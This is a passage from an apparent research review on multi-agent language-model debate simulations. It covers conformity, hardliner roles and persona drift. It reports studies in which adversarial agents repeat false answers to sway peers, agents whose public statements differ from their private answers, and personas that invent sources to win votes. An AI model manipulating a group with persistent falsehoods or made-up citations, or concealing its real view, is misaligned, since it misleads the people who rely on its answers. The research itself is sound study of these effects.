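Here ρ measures how strongly the three agents tend to be right or wrong together. The group counts as three voters if their errors are independent (ρ = 0) and as one if they always succeed or fail together (ρ = 1). On questions that had divided the agents, groups had 1.02–1.07 effective voters after twelve rounds of debate, compared with 1.70–2.10 after reflection. Three agents that agreed after debate therefore provided little more support for an answer than one.

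Unlike this calculation, counting unanimous groups doesn't require an answer key. For Qwen3.5-9B, debate raised unanimity by 37 percentage points more than reflection did on moral trade-offs, and by 34 points more on public policy. Debate made almost no difference on clear moral norms, such as whether a student should submit a classmate's essay as their own, because the agents already agreed.

Private reflection produced much less agreement here than the second look did in Shu's experiment. Shu's judges chose between only two verdicts, and his settings made their answers as repeatable as possible, whereas Batra and colleagues let answers vary at random. Either difference might explain the gap. Experimenters therefore have to measure instability in each simulation rather than reuse a figure from another.

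### What an agent can represent without stating it

Ni and Zou (2026), in *Silent Dissent*, looked inside models that had given way. They used facts that take two steps to work out, such as the capital of the country where the Sagrada Família is located. To get from the church to Madrid, a model normally has to represent Spain, which nobody mentions. In their illustration, the agent answers Madrid, three scripted peers all say Rome, and the agent completes the statement again. Ni and Zou asked whether an agent that now says Rome still represents Spain. Nearly all the agents that gave in did so on other kinds of facts, such as a person's country of birth.

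A language model turns text into lists of numbers and transforms them in a series of layers, the last of which determines the next word. Ni and Zou examined the earlier layers with the Jacobian lens, a tool that estimates which words the numbers in a given layer would lead the model to produce. It bases the estimate on how changes in that layer affect the output on average, and ranks the whole vocabulary. The score is the share of readings in which the unstated premise (here Spain) ranks among the top 100 words, minus the same share for an unrelated place, so a score of 0 means that both rank there equally often.

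The table shows how often agents gave in to three peers and how strongly those that gave in still represented their original premise. The "hidden" runs replaced the agent's answer with a note that it had submitted one.

| Model | Gave in, own answer visible | Gave in, own answer hidden | Premise score, visible | Premise score, hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 8% | 89% | 0.85 | 0.43 |
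| Qwen3.6-27B | 39% | 73% | 0.22 | 0.29 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 25% | 36% | 0.24 | 0.37 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 90% | 71% | 0.03 | 0.25 |

When their earlier answers were hidden, agents that gave in still represented the original premise in all four models, so they must have worked it out again from the question. In the two Qwen models, that premise could still influence the answer. When Ni and Zou shifted Qwen3.5-4B's internal representation towards the original premise, the model's next word matched its original answer in 41% of cases, compared with 8% when they shifted it towards an unrelated premise. The same intervention had no effect in Gemma or Llama.

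A model can represent a premise without believing it. A model that reads about the Sagrada Família may compute "Spain" regardless of what it then writes. On average, agents that gave in also represented a premise that would support their peers' answer. A low score is even weaker evidence of what a model believes. When a coordinator ordered agents to state a given answer regardless of their beliefs, the original premise almost disappeared in three of the four models, although nobody had tried to persuade them.

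Hiding the earlier answer matters more for someone designing a simulation. It raised yielding in Qwen3.5-4B from 8% to 89%, although the peers said the same thing in both cases. The model may have repeated its own answer when it could see it, and otherwise copied the only answer left in the transcript. Llama gave in less often with its answer hidden. But Batra and colleagues found that all three of their models gave a passage more weight when the prompt labelled it as the agent's own earlier response. Whether the program shows the parent what she said last round may therefore affect her firmness more than anything the hardliner says.

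### When the private answer moves first

Ni and Zou's agents faced a unanimous group, but a hardliner is usually in a minority. In *Believed but Not Said*, Huang, Zou and colleagues (2026) put one or three adversaries among ten agents that discussed a factual question for 16 rounds. The adversaries kept asserting the same false answer. After each round, they asked every ordinary agent, in a separate call, for its own answer, which the others never saw. Without adversaries, 0.6% of ordinary agents privately gave the false answer at the end. The share was 44.8% with one adversary and 60.5% with three.

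Much of this change did not show in the discussion. With three adversaries, the agents gave the false answer privately in 51.6% of turns but endorsed it publicly in only 19.7%. In one debate about the birthplace of the painter Jan van de Cappelle, an agent wrongly answered in private that he was born in Orchies. In the discussion, it only praised two adversaries for their confidence in Orchies and asked whether there was a specific reason for it. Agents that kept the true answer in private almost never endorsed the false one, but they openly rejected it in only 61.9% of their turns.

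Huang and colleagues included the recent discussion in the private question and asked each agent to answer based on both its own knowledge and that discussion, so some agents may have reported what the group had been saying. The false answers persisted when the researchers asked for the agent's own view instead, but the agent was still responding to a prompt full of the adversaries' claims.

*Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (2026) reports the reverse mismatch. Each scenario put 20 agents in a social discussion and assigned 16 of them a private view that opposed the public norm. Across eight models, 64–94% of these dissenters conformed in public. Another benchmark, *Phantom Consensus* (2026), covers cases in which agents misjudge their peers' private views and move towards a group opinion that those peers don't hold.

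Huang and colleagues note that human majorities mostly produce public agreement without private change, while persistent minorities shift private judgment more than public behaviour. This would fit both results, but the experiments also differ in where the agents' private views came from. Huang and colleagues' agents answered from their own knowledge and the discussion, whereas researchers had assigned the conforming dissenters their view. Simulated citizens are usually assigned theirs too, so a simulated parent could well keep her assigned view in private and say what the group says. A transcript could therefore overstate or understate the hardliner's influence. Private ballots would help detect either error.

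### Why did the opinion committees hardly move?

In *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, committee members kept their initial option in 92–97% of comparisons, which seems hard to reconcile with groups that almost always become unanimous. The committees discussed 50 survey questions, including whether homosexuality is morally acceptable and whether university matters more for boys than for girls.

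Much of the contradiction may come from what each study counts. Batra and colleagues' figure covers only groups that began with a disagreement, while the committee figure also includes members whose groups agreed from the start. If 15% of three-member debates began with a two-to-one split and the minority member switched, while the rest began unanimous and stayed that way, every debate would end unanimous and 95% of members would still have kept their initial option. The committees do seem to have started from broad agreement, since members who had no instructions about tone strongly agreed with 65–92% of the messages they answered.

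The pressure also differed. The two-member committees had no majority to join, and even in the three-member ones each reply answered a single message. Ni and Zou likewise found that one scripted peer moved at most 10% of agents. When the committee study forced one member to oppose the other, 7.7% of the recipients changed their option, compared with 6.4% without the intervention. But this opposition lasted for one message, and the debate ended with the recipient's reply. Huang and colleagues' adversaries had 16 rounds, and a single ordinary agent facing one of them still ended on the false answer in 45.6% of cases. This suggests that persistence matters, although the studies also used different models and questions.

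Committee members also saw their own initial answers at every turn. Before Qwen3.8-27B stated an answer, it assigned a probability of 45.9% to the option it later chose. This rose to 93.0% once its answer was in the prompt. Seeing their own answers can't be the whole explanation, since Batra and colleagues' agents also saw their own previous responses and still converged.

The kind of question also doesn't seem to explain why the committees stayed steady, because debate had one of its largest effects on agreement when Batra and colleagues used moral trade-offs. Their models were much smaller, though, and the committees used newer ones that reasoned before each reply. Nobody has run the same models on the same questions under both procedures, so it is unclear how much of the remaining difference comes from the models rather than the procedure.

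The committees also produced some of the better evidence of persuasion. Members that reported strong agreement with a peer's objection switched options in 55–100% of cases, although each type of committee had only 16 to 20 such cases. In one case, a member switched after its peer pointed out the ordinary reading of the survey question, which the member's own reasoning had overlooked. Members could also respond to an argument without switching, which a count of changed options misses. In the forced test, Qwen3.8-27B rated its earlier statement of its position 6.76 out of 7 after reading neutral filler, but 5.54 after reading the opposing argument.

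### What agreement beside a hardliner shows

Habermas holds that agreement on a norm counts only if people accept it because of the reasons for it. Agreement reached in a debate with a hardliner is weak evidence that reasons persuaded the agents, because agents can converge after seeing only one another's answers, and they may choose an answer before they write an explanation for it.

A group that must be unanimous can agree only on a hardliner's position, because the hardliner can veto any other. Unanimity then shows that the others stopped resisting, which they might have done for any of the four causes.

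Researchers can also use the method of asking again under different conditions for moral questions. A researcher can save each citizen's first answer, then ask her again alone, again with a list of the others' positions, and again with their arguments. Each condition needs several runs, because a single repeat doesn't show that an answer is stable. To test whether the quality of the arguments matters, the researcher can replace strong arguments with weak ones of similar length for the same position. If just as many citizens adopt that position, the merits of the arguments probably didn't persuade them. Someone has to judge which moral arguments are strong, and people will dispute some of those judgments, but nobody has to know whether the school should cancel the lessons.

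This test has to cover the other citizens' messages as well as the hardliner's. Even if the hardliner's messages contain only his demand, a citizen who has already given way can supply arguments for it, and those arguments may persuade the next citizen.

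## What moves the verdict when the question is moral?

Language models can differ greatly in how readily they give way on a moral question, even when nobody has told them to hold a position. In five experiments, models discussed moral cases without a planted hardliner, so the results don't measure how much influence one would have. Ricaud and Galushko's assemblies included an adversary, but they were drafting a constitution. The five experiments show that other factors can decide a verdict, including which model an agent runs on, who speaks first and what the final ballot allows. A researcher could easily mistake the effect of any of these for a hardliner's influence.

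### Unequal willingness to revise

*Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate* (Sachdeva and van Nuenen, 2025) had GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash judge 1,000 disputes from "Am I the Asshole", a Reddit community where people describe a conflict and ask who was at fault. It used the posts that had divided commenters most. A model could blame the narrator, the other party, both or neither, or ask for more information. In the main experiment, two models answered at the same time. If they disagreed, they read each other's verdicts and explanations and answered again, for up to four rounds. Their instructions were to put the correct verdict ahead of agreement.

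| Pair | First model changed its verdict | Second model changed its verdict | No agreement after four rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude and GPT-4.1 | 28.2% | 3.1% | 9.4% |
| Gemini and GPT-4.1 | 41.2% | 0.6% | 17.4% |
| Claude and Gemini | 34.1% | 33.3% | 11.5% |

The percentages are shares of all 1,000 disputes, including those on which the two models agreed from the start. GPT-4.1 and Gemini began with different verdicts in about 460 disputes, and GPT-4.1 changed its verdict in six of them.

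GPT-4.1, the model that revised its verdicts least, mostly prevailed. In both of its pairings, the final verdicts were distributed much like its opening ones. It began by blaming only the other party in 79–85% of disputes, while Claude and Gemini did so in just over half. Gemini blamed the narrator alone in about a third, and its most common change when debating GPT-4.1 was from blaming the narrator to blaming the other party. GPT-4.1 had not been instructed to be stubborn, so a researcher who used it to play one citizen in the school debate and Gemini to play another could have created a stubborn participant by accident.

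A model can prevail in a debate without revising less often than its opponent. Claude and Gemini changed their verdicts about equally often when they debated each other, yet their joint verdicts blamed the narrator alone or both parties about as often as Claude's opening verdicts had. Llama 3.1 8B changed its verdict more than any other model, in 45% of disputes, but 28–31% of its debates ended without agreement. The larger Llama 3.1 70B failed to agree about half as often. A weak model may therefore keep a group from reaching a result without being stubborn, by changing its verdict at the wrong moments.

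Some of these changes may have had little to do with the other model. Sachdeva and van Nuenen also asked each model for its verdicts outside a debate. GPT-4.1's opening verdicts in the debates matched these in 85–87% of cases, Claude's in 71–78% and Gemini's in only 53–54%. The prompt seems to explain part of Gemini's low figure, because Gemini blamed both parties in about 25% of its verdicts outside a debate but in only 6–7% of its opening verdicts in one. The model that revised most was also the one whose judgment depended most on how the question was asked. Without runs in which each model reconsidered its verdict alone, we can't tell how many of Gemini's changes were due to GPT-4.1's arguments.

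### Did the models come to share values?

Sachdeva and van Nuenen looked for persuasion in the explanations as well as the verdicts. Another model labelled each explanation with up to five values from a list of 48, such as personal autonomy or empathy. They measured the overlap between two explanations as the number of values in both, divided by the number in either:

$$J(V_1, V_2) = \frac{|V_1 \cap V_2|}{|V_1 \cup V_2|}$$

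In debates between GPT-4.1 and Gemini that began with disagreement and ended in agreement, the average overlap between the values in their explanations rose from 0.27 to 0.42. On this measure, two explanations with five values each score 0.43 if they share three. In debates where the same pair never agreed, overlap rose only from 0.23 to 0.27. Claude and Gemini also took up values that GPT-4.1 had stressed, particularly those about personal liberty.

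This could mean that the other models changed their verdicts because they found GPT-4.1's values persuasive, but they may also have changed their verdicts first and adopted the values afterward. A model that has switched to blaming the other party needs an explanation that fits its new verdict, and the values that fit are likely to be those its opponent has just used. The overlap in values after a change of verdict was about the same as in rounds of agreement generally, as one would expect if the verdict changed first. Batra and colleagues' finding that agents often settle on a new answer before they write any reasoning also suggests this order.

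One variation came closer to an adversarial debate by telling both models to prioritize convincing their opponent. They revised less, and the share of debates without agreement rose to 18.4% for Claude and GPT-4.1, 23.9% for Gemini and GPT-4.1, and 15.4% for Claude and Gemini. Another prompt gave agreement and correctness equal weight. GPT-4.1 then revised more often, though still less than the others, and failures to agree fell to 6–7% in its two pairings. Because both models always received the same prompt, the first variation resembles a contest between two advocates more than a discussion with one stubborn participant. It suggests that telling models to persuade can cause deadlock, but it doesn't show whether a lone advocate would win over a group.

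### Who speaks first?

GPT-4.1 behaved very differently when the models spoke in turn. Nearly 90% of debates ended in the first round when GPT-4.1 read Claude's verdict before answering, but only about 40% did when GPT-4.1 went first. That is lower than the 66% of disputes on which the two models agreed when they answered at the same time, so Claude may sometimes have moved away from a verdict it had just read. Gemini, like GPT-4.1, agreed with whoever had spoken before it in roughly 90% of cases.

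To separate loyalty to an earlier verdict from conformity, Sachdeva and van Nuenen fitted a statistical model to all the debates. The probability that model *m* gives verdict *v* on dispute *d* is proportional to

$$\exp\!\big(\theta_{mv} + \phi_{dv} + \alpha_m \mathbf{1}[v = v_{m,r-1}] + \gamma_{\text{prev},m}\, n^{\text{prev}}_{v} + \gamma_{\text{within},m}\, n^{\text{within}}_{v}\big)$$

The first two terms are the model's general preference for the verdict and the dispute's tendency to attract it. The third, inertia, applies if the model gave this verdict in the previous round. The last two depend on how many times other models have given it, the first counting earlier rounds and the second counting the current round so far. The table shows how much each factor multiplies the odds that a model gives a verdict.

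| Model | Gave this verdict last round | Each time another model gave it in earlier rounds | Each time another model gave it earlier in this round |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 8.3 | 1.3 | 9.2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 4.4 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 2.8 | 1.0 | 5.2 |

Suppose a model blamed the other party last round and now reads a new verdict that blames the narrator. Leaving the other terms aside, GPT-4.1's earlier verdict and the new one have nearly equal and opposite effects (8.3 and 9.2), while Claude's earlier verdict has more than four times the effect of the new one. Whether GPT-4.1 seems stubborn or compliant therefore depends heavily on the procedure. DeepSeek-V3.2's own earlier verdicts influenced it about as much as GPT-4.1's did, but it became less likely to choose a verdict that another model had just given.

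GPT-4.1's stubbornness and its compliance may have the same cause. When the models answer at the same time, GPT-4.1 has already written a verdict before it reads another model's. When it speaks second, the only verdict in its prompt is another model's. Persona debates by Liu, Song and colleagues offer some support for this. All their agents had given a verdict before the debate, and reversing the speaking order made no significant difference to how often they agreed.

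When three models spoke in turn, they agreed on virtually every dispute, but their verdict depended on the speaking order. When GPT-4.1 opened and Claude spoke last, the group blamed only the other party in over 70% of disputes. This effect disappeared when Claude spoke second. In the school debate, a hardliner who always speaks first could therefore seem persuasive when any other opening speaker would have had the same effect. Sachdeva and van Nuenen ran each debate only once and note that newer models have replaced those they tested, so the ranking of models matters less than the size of the differences.

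### Why do groups accept more harm?

In the Reddit debates, one model often pulled another towards its verdict. A group can also shift when all its members are copies of the same model. In *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues (2025) gave six models dilemmas in which harming someone would produce a greater benefit for others. Each model rated from 1 to 7 how acceptable the harmful choice was, first alone and then in groups of two or three copies. The groups talked for six rounds, working towards a shared judgment, and each agent then gave a final rating in private.

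The groups found the harm more acceptable, but only in "personal" dilemmas, where an agent would inflict it directly, for example by pushing one person to his death to save five. There was no significant change in "impersonal" ones, such as flipping a switch that kills one and saves several. Keshmirian and colleagues estimated the effect with a model that can be simplified to

$$\log \frac{\Pr(Y > k)}{\Pr(Y \le k)} = \beta \cdot \text{Group} - \kappa_k + \text{effects of the dilemma}$$

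Here *Y* is the rating, κₖ is the threshold for point *k* on the scale, and Group is 1 for agents in a group and 0 for agents alone. For personal dilemmas β was 0.59, so being in a group multiplied the odds of a rating above any given point by e^0.59, or about 1.8. An agent with a 30% chance of rating the harm above 4 when alone would have about a 44% chance in a group.

Pairs shifted as much as groups of three, within the margin of error. The effect varied more between models than between group sizes. Being in a group multiplied the odds by about 5.2 for Gemma 3, 3.4 for Qwen3 and 2.2 for Llama 3.3. GPT-4.1 had the smallest effect, at about 1.8, and it was significant only in groups of three.

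Groups of people also accept more harm for the greater good than individuals do, and Keshmirian and colleagues cite research that attributes this to people caring more about consequences when they are in groups. They propose different mechanisms for language models. Some groups seem to become less sensitive to moral rules, while others seem to become more impartial, giving strangers the same weight as people close to them. The paper's text reports that impartial concern increased across the models, but the estimates for individual models show significant decreases in three of the six and no significant increase in any. For five models, the estimates also show a significant increase in willingness to harm one person to benefit others. Unless some of the estimates have the wrong sign, tolerance of harm explains the shift better than impartiality does.

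On another questionnaire, the shift pooled across models was significant only for actions that had the best consequences without breaking a moral rule, but GPT-4.1's groups shifted on actions that did break one. Emotional language, abstraction and a focus on harm help predict such judgments in people, but they did not account for the shift in the models' ratings. The comparison with agents answering alone does not show that hearing from peers caused the shift, because six rounds of discussion also give an agent more text to reason from.

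In a simulated moral debate, the direction of a shift in opinion matters more than its cause. Suppose a hardliner insists that a hospital should sacrifice a few patients whenever this saves more. If the citizens accept more harm in round six than in round one, he may have had no influence on the change. As with the extremists in EXAM, only a full run without him would show whether he did.

### Which personas get their way?

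Keshmirian and colleagues did not assign characters to their agents. In *Synthetic Socratic Debates*, Liu, Song and colleagues (2025) gave each agent a detailed persona that combined an age, gender, country, social class, political ideology and personality. They sampled 500 of these combinations and ran the debates with GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3-235B. The agents debated 131 contested disputes between people in relationships. In each debate, two personas that initially disagreed took turns for up to five rounds, rating who was more to blame from 1 (the person who posted the dispute) to 5 (the others), and stopped once their ratings converged.

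Ideology and personality had the strongest effects. Authoritarian personas, on the left and right, reached agreement less often and more slowly than libertarian ones. Personas high in openness, agreeableness or conscientiousness agreed more often. Those low in openness, agreeableness or extraversion were more likely to keep their original view when a debate ended in agreement. Overall, libertarian-left personas were the most effective and authoritarian-right ones did poorly.

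Liu and colleagues measured agreement and success separately. A persona's "self-alignment" is the share of its debates ending in agreement in which it kept its initial answer, so debates that ended in deadlock do not count. The share of all its debates that a persona wins is

$$\text{share won} = \text{consensus rate} \times \text{self-alignment rate}$$

A persona that reaches agreement in 80% of its debates and gets its way in 45% of those wins 36% of all its debates. One that reaches agreement in only 50% and gets its way in 60% of those wins 30%, and the other half of its debates end in deadlock. The second persona would look more powerful if a researcher counted only the debates that ended in agreement. For a hardliner, the deadlock rate could matter more than the win rate.

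These personas are not hardliners, because no authoritarian persona was told to reject reasons, and Liu and colleagues let every agent argue as it saw fit. The results suggest that giving a model an intolerant ideology makes agreement less likely but doesn't make the model good at winning. They don't show what the same model would do if it were also told never to concede.

Liu and colleagues note that many of their results match research on people. For example, they suggest that liberals' emphasis on care and fairness makes their arguments more persuasive. The models' own opinions might also have helped some personas. GPT-4o without a persona blamed authors less than any group of personas did, and the libertarian-left personas blamed them least of the four ideologies. Personas debating the libertarian-left ones may therefore have drifted towards GPT-4o's own view, which would have looked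 like persuasion. This can't be the whole explanation, because the main results were similar for Llama 4 Maverick, which blamed authors more without a persona than its personas did.

Casting an agent as a party to the dispute also had a large effect. GPT-4o's average rating was 2.72 when its personas judged the case from outside, 3.30 when they imagined being the author, and 1.82 when they imagined being the opponent. The parent in the school debate has a child in the lessons, so prompting an agent to be her may produce a different position from prompting it to judge the dispute as an outsider with the same traits. This test covered only verdicts given before any debate, so it doesn't show whether parties to a dispute also hold out longer.

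### What changes when the panel changes?

In *Simulating Ethics*, Zohny (2025) used ADEPT, a program that runs ethical debates between personas. The scenario was a health system in England with 32 ventilators for 58 patients who needed one. Six personas, all played by OpenAI's o3 model, made opening statements, replied to one another and voted in secret on four policies. Zohny then replaced two of the personas and ran the debate again to see how the other four would respond.

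Three of the policies received votes. One reassessed patients every 48 hours and let doctors move a ventilator from a worsening patient to another. A second ranked patients by prognosis and broke ties for the last ventilator with a weighted lottery. A third allocated each ventilator once and prohibited moving it while it was still helping the patient.

| Persona | First panel | Second panel |
|---|---|---|
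| Disability-rights advocate | Lottery | Lottery |
| Intensive-care nurse | Reassessment | Lottery |
| Consequentialist | Reassessment | Lottery |
| Virtue ethicist | Lottery | Single allocation |
| Catholic bioethicist | Lottery | (replaced) |
| Care ethicist | Lottery | (replaced) |
| Deontologist | (not included) | Single allocation |
| Legal adviser | (not included) | Lottery |

Zohny concludes that a panel's membership can materially change the outcome, but the lottery won by four votes to two in both panels. The panels differed in who supported the lottery, on what grounds, and which policy came second. According to the paper's abstract, four continuing members changed their positions, but only three changed their votes. If the panels had needed unanimity, neither would have reached a decision.

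Some of the switches look like responses to new reasons. The legal adviser argued that no English authority supported withdrawing a ventilator from one patient to give it to another. The nurse and the consequentialist, who had favoured allowing this in the first debate, then voted against it. The consequentialist now counted lawsuits, lost public trust and trauma among staff as harms. Zohny found this revised calculation "adaptively convenient", because the consequentialist did not explain where the new figures came from. He also warns that personas invent sources, and two studies the care ethicist cited did not support the claims attributed to them. An agent can therefore change its vote in response to a new argument based on false claims, and a hardliner might sway a panel by inventing a legal rule.

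Zohny ran each panel only once. Jang and colleagues found that personas can change their answers without any debate, so a switch or two among four continuing members could happen by chance. Zohny also suggests that o3 itself may lean towards a policy that seems fair and uncontroversial, which would explain why such different panels preferred the lottery. Several runs of each panel would show whether the new members caused the switches. Running the first panel with only one member replaced would then show whose presence mattered.

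### How did agreement rise from 6% to 95%?

Unlike ADEPT, which changed only the members, *Narration-of-Thought* (Cooper and Velásquez, 2026) kept the roles in each debate and changed the procedure. Its main contribution is a prompt that makes a model reason in story form. The model names a protagonist, lists everyone affected, follows the consequences and states what remains uncertain before it commits to a decision. Cooper and Velásquez then used this prompt in debates among three agents with conflicting stakes: the one who had to make the decision, the person most affected by it, and someone else with an interest in it.

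The debates covered five scenarios, including a whistleblower at a drug company and the care of an ageing parent. Cooper and Velásquez compared four versions of the procedure.

| Procedure | Debates ending in full agreement |
|---|---|
| Agents choose from a fixed list of actions | 6% |
| Agents can also propose actions of their own | 9% |
| Agents respond to a moderator's compromise with accept, accept with changes, or reject | 0% |
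| Agents vote to accept or reject a revised compromise | 95% |

In the second version, the agents often proposed new actions, and the moderator could find a coherent compromise in 82% of debates, but the agents did not reach it by themselves. In the third, no agent rejected the compromise outright, but every agent wanted a different change. In the fourth, the moderator tried to include all three changes in a new proposal, which the agents had to accept or reject.

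The 95% figure is 78 of the 82 debates that reached this vote. The other 18 of the planned 100 never got a compromise to vote on. If they count as failures, full agreement was 78%, still far above 6%. In a second test with 30 everyday dilemmas and two models, 22 of 60 debates ended in agreement without a vote, and 35 of the remaining 38 reached full agreement after one. That makes 57 of 60, although Cooper and Velásquez report 100% "combined convergence".

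It is unclear how much of this near-unanimity reflects agreement and how much came from the ballot, because the last step changed two things at once. The proposal now addressed the agents' objections, and the option to accept with changes was gone. An agent that still had reservations could express them only by rejecting the whole proposal. No agents had rejected the earlier compromise, although they could have, so a forced vote on that version might also have produced near-unanimity without any agent changing position.

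There is some evidence that the new proposal mattered. By Cooper and Velásquez's count, it addressed an average of 2.98 of the three requested changes. Agents could still reject it, and the four rejections among 246 votes came from agents whose interests it seriously harmed, such as the whistleblower's senior colleague. Replacing the moderator, GPT-4o-mini, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 made no significant difference, which suggests that the result doesn't depend on one model's skill at drafting compromises. None of this shows how the agents would have voted if they could still have asked for changes.

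Two further conditions would show whether the ballot or the revision produced the agreement. In the first, agents would vote to accept or reject the original compromise. If almost all accepted it, the ballot would be responsible. In the second, agents would respond to the revised compromise with all three options. If almost all agreed to it, the revision would have met their objections. Even then, an agent that accepts a compromise may merely prefer it to having no decision, which falls short of the agreement Habermas has in mind. Cooper and Velásquez caution that convergence produced by a procedure is not the consent of the people the agents represent.

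A hardliner would strain this procedure far more than the agents in these debates did, because they were all willing to say what change would satisfy them. His veto could reduce full agreement from 95% to zero, and the moderator might try to prevent this by giving him more of what he wants. In the school debate, all six participants could then be on record as agreeing to cancel half the lessons because one of them refused anything milder.

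## Does a model told to play a hardliner stay one?

A model playing a hardliner can capture or derail a discussion only while it stays in the role, and models don't always do so. In Amayuelas and colleagues' debates, GPT-4o often gave the right answer when told to defend a wrong one, though it may have been correcting an error it recognised. The questions in Ricaud and Galushko's constitutional assemblies had no set right answer, yet some models dropped an authoritarian role entirely.

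### An authoritarian who votes for everything

Ricaud and Galushko ran 40 assemblies with six model families. The delegates had to draft the rights, obligations and red lines of a nation of AI agents in a virtual world. Every assembly had an idealist, a pragmatist, a libertarian, a communitarian and an expert on digital rights. Half also had the Hegemon, an authoritarian who could consult three academic texts on authoritarian constitutions. Humans could enter the virtual world in only some sessions in each half.

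The delegates first proposed articles without seeing one another's. A neutral Secretary pooled the proposals and removed the names. The delegates reacted to the anonymous proposals and then made their final arguments. The Secretary drafted a constitution from these reactions and arguments, and the delegates voted for or against each provision.

The Hegemon opposed 25.4% of provisions, compared with 14.9% for the libertarian and 1.9% each for the communitarian and the pragmatist. Its record varied widely between models. When played by GLM-4.5-Air, it opposed 94% of provisions. When played by Mistral Small 3.2 or Elephant Alpha, it voted for every provision and agreed with the other delegates during the debate. Those two models account for six of the 20 sessions with a Hegemon. If all sessions had about the same number of votes, the Hegemons played by the other three models (DeepSeek V3.2,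 GPT-OSS-120B and Gemini 2.5 Flash) together opposed only about 27% of provisions. Gemini's libertarian, an ordinary delegate, opposed 37%.

It is hard to say what share of provisions a realistic hardliner would oppose. An authoritarian would presumably oppose a right to refuse reprogramming, but has no obvious reason to oppose a ban on irreversible environmental harm, which most assemblies adopted. A Hegemon that opposes 94% of provisions may be a caricature, though the figure comes from only two sessions.

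The Mistral and Elephant Hegemons' opening proposals were already indistinguishable from cooperative ones. They wrote these before reading anyone else's, so pressure from the other delegates did not cause the collapse. A researcher who had used only Mistral might have concluded that authoritarian opposition has no effect on a deliberation, even though the assembly contained no such opposition.

### Why even a working Hegemon left no trace

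The final constitutions covered the same themes with and without the Hegemon, even in the models where it opposed provisions. This is partly because Ricaud and Galushko analysed the text that the Secretary drafted before the vote, so no vote could change it. A lone opponent could not have defeated a provision under majority rule anyway. The Hegemon could influence the text only through its reactions and its final argument, or through opening proposals that the other delegates took up.

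The Hegemon may have had more influence than the themes suggest. When Ricaud and Galushko traced clauses back to the opening proposals, 7% of those with an identifiable source came from the Hegemon, compared with about 15% each for most other delegates. But the Hegemon attended only half the sessions, so its share in those sessions was probably close to theirs. The themes also show a clause's subject but not its position, so a clause that lets the state inspect an agent's memory and one that forbids it could fall under the same theme.

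The order of the proposals had a clearer effect than the Hegemon did. The digital rights expert supplied 36% of the traceable clauses, apparently because its file name came first alphabetically, which put its proposals at the top of the Secretary's list in all 40 sessions.

### Agreeable models make poor villains

Training that rewards helpful and pleasant answers could make a model a poor hardliner from its first sentence. *The Social Laboratory* (2025) ran 362 debates between copies of Llama 3.2 3B, with a neutral moderator and no instruction to seek consensus. The agents' final positions were usually similar in meaning, and more so after seven rounds than after three. Llama 3.2 3B is a very small model, though, and measures of similarity in meaning can score opposing statements on the same topic as close.

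Yi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Too Good to be Bad*, tested whether models can play immoral characters. They took 800 characters from fiction, 200 at each of four moral levels, and had 18 model configurations continue scenes in character. Another language model then deducted points for anything that didn't fit the character. Average scores fell from 3.21 for moral paragons and 3.14 for flawed but good characters to 2.71 for egoists and 2.62 for villains. Most of the drop came between the flawed but good characters and the egoists, who are selfish but not malicious.

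Some failures were caricatures. In a scene where two scheming rulers test each other's intentions, Claude Opus 4.1 wrote a shouting match with physical threats, while GLM-4.6 kept the threats veiled. Across all the villains, hypocrisy and deceit were among the traits that lowered models' scores the most. A hardliner who openly refuses to argue may therefore be easier to simulate than one who feigns reasonableness to delay a vote. One of the best-played villains was Old Whateley, an H. P. Lovecraft character whose listed traits include "stubborn".

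Yi and colleagues blame safety training, because models with a reputation for strong safety training, such as Claude, played villains worse than their general ability would suggest. This evidence is indirect, since they did not compare the same model before and after such training. GLM-4.6 ranked first at playing villains and its predecessor, GLM-4.5, ranked eleventh, so a developer's general approach to safety can't fully explain the results.

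### The pull of the model's own politics

A model's drift towards its own opinion can also soften a role that conflicts with that opinion. In *Systematic Biases in LLM Simulations of Debates* (Taubenfeld, Dover and colleagues, 2024), simulated Republicans and Democrats debated gun violence, racism, climate change and illegal immigration. A third agent was told only that it was an American, so its views stood for the model's own. After each round, the agents rated how serious the problem was from 0 to 10, and these ratings stayed out of the conversation.

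The third agent kept its position while the partisans moved towards it. When it leaned to one side, the partisan on the other side moved the most. The partisans drifted the same way when the researchers removed the third agent, so they weren't simply deferring to it. Even Republican agents that talked only to other Republican agents became more moderate, whereas like-minded people often become more extreme when they talk to each other.

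Taubenfeld and colleagues then changed the model's leaning to see whether the agents' views would shift with it. They asked a partisan agent 100 political questions, collected 20 answers to each, and trained Mistral 7B on these 2,000 examples. Agents running on the retrained model moved towards its new leaning, although their background stories had not changed. This is much stronger evidence than the drift alone that the model's leaning causes the agents to drift.

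The models in that study date from 2023, but newer ones show similar patterns. In a climate debate in *Revealing Political Bias in LLMs through Structured Multi-Agent Debate* (2025), a Republican agent running on Llama 3.2 gradually moved toward the neutral agent's position, while the Democrat hardly moved. Jang and colleagues started groups of GPT-6-sol personas with everyone on one side, everyone on the other, or an even split. On six of seven policy questions, all three groups ended close together, sometimes with a majority for a side that nobody in the group had held at the start.

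Collapse may therefore affect hardliners on only one side of a debate. Suppose the model in the school debate favours teaching children about other religions. It might soften when playing the man who wants to cancel the lessons, but stay firm when playing an equally intolerant participant who wants to force them on every family. A researcher could easily mistake this for a difference between the two kinds of people.

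### Roles that fade

A model that begins in character can lose the role as the conversation gets longer. In *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, Leins, Haase and colleagues (2026) measured this in 1,200 conversations. GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and two smaller models each played a student with ADHD telling a friend about the school day. The researchers chose ADHD because its symptoms are observable and can be rated with a standard questionnaire. Each conversation had 28 turns, half of them the student's. After every four turns, four models that had not seen the role description rated 18 symptoms, giving a total score from 0 to 54.

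| Intervention | First score | Final score | Decline slowed by |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.5 | 7.6 | – |
| Two-sentence reminder of the role, three times | 26.9 | 10.9 | 22% |
| Full role description repeated, three times | 26.3 | 13.2 | 35% |
| Correction written for the behaviour that had drifted | 26.6 | 18.9 | 87% |

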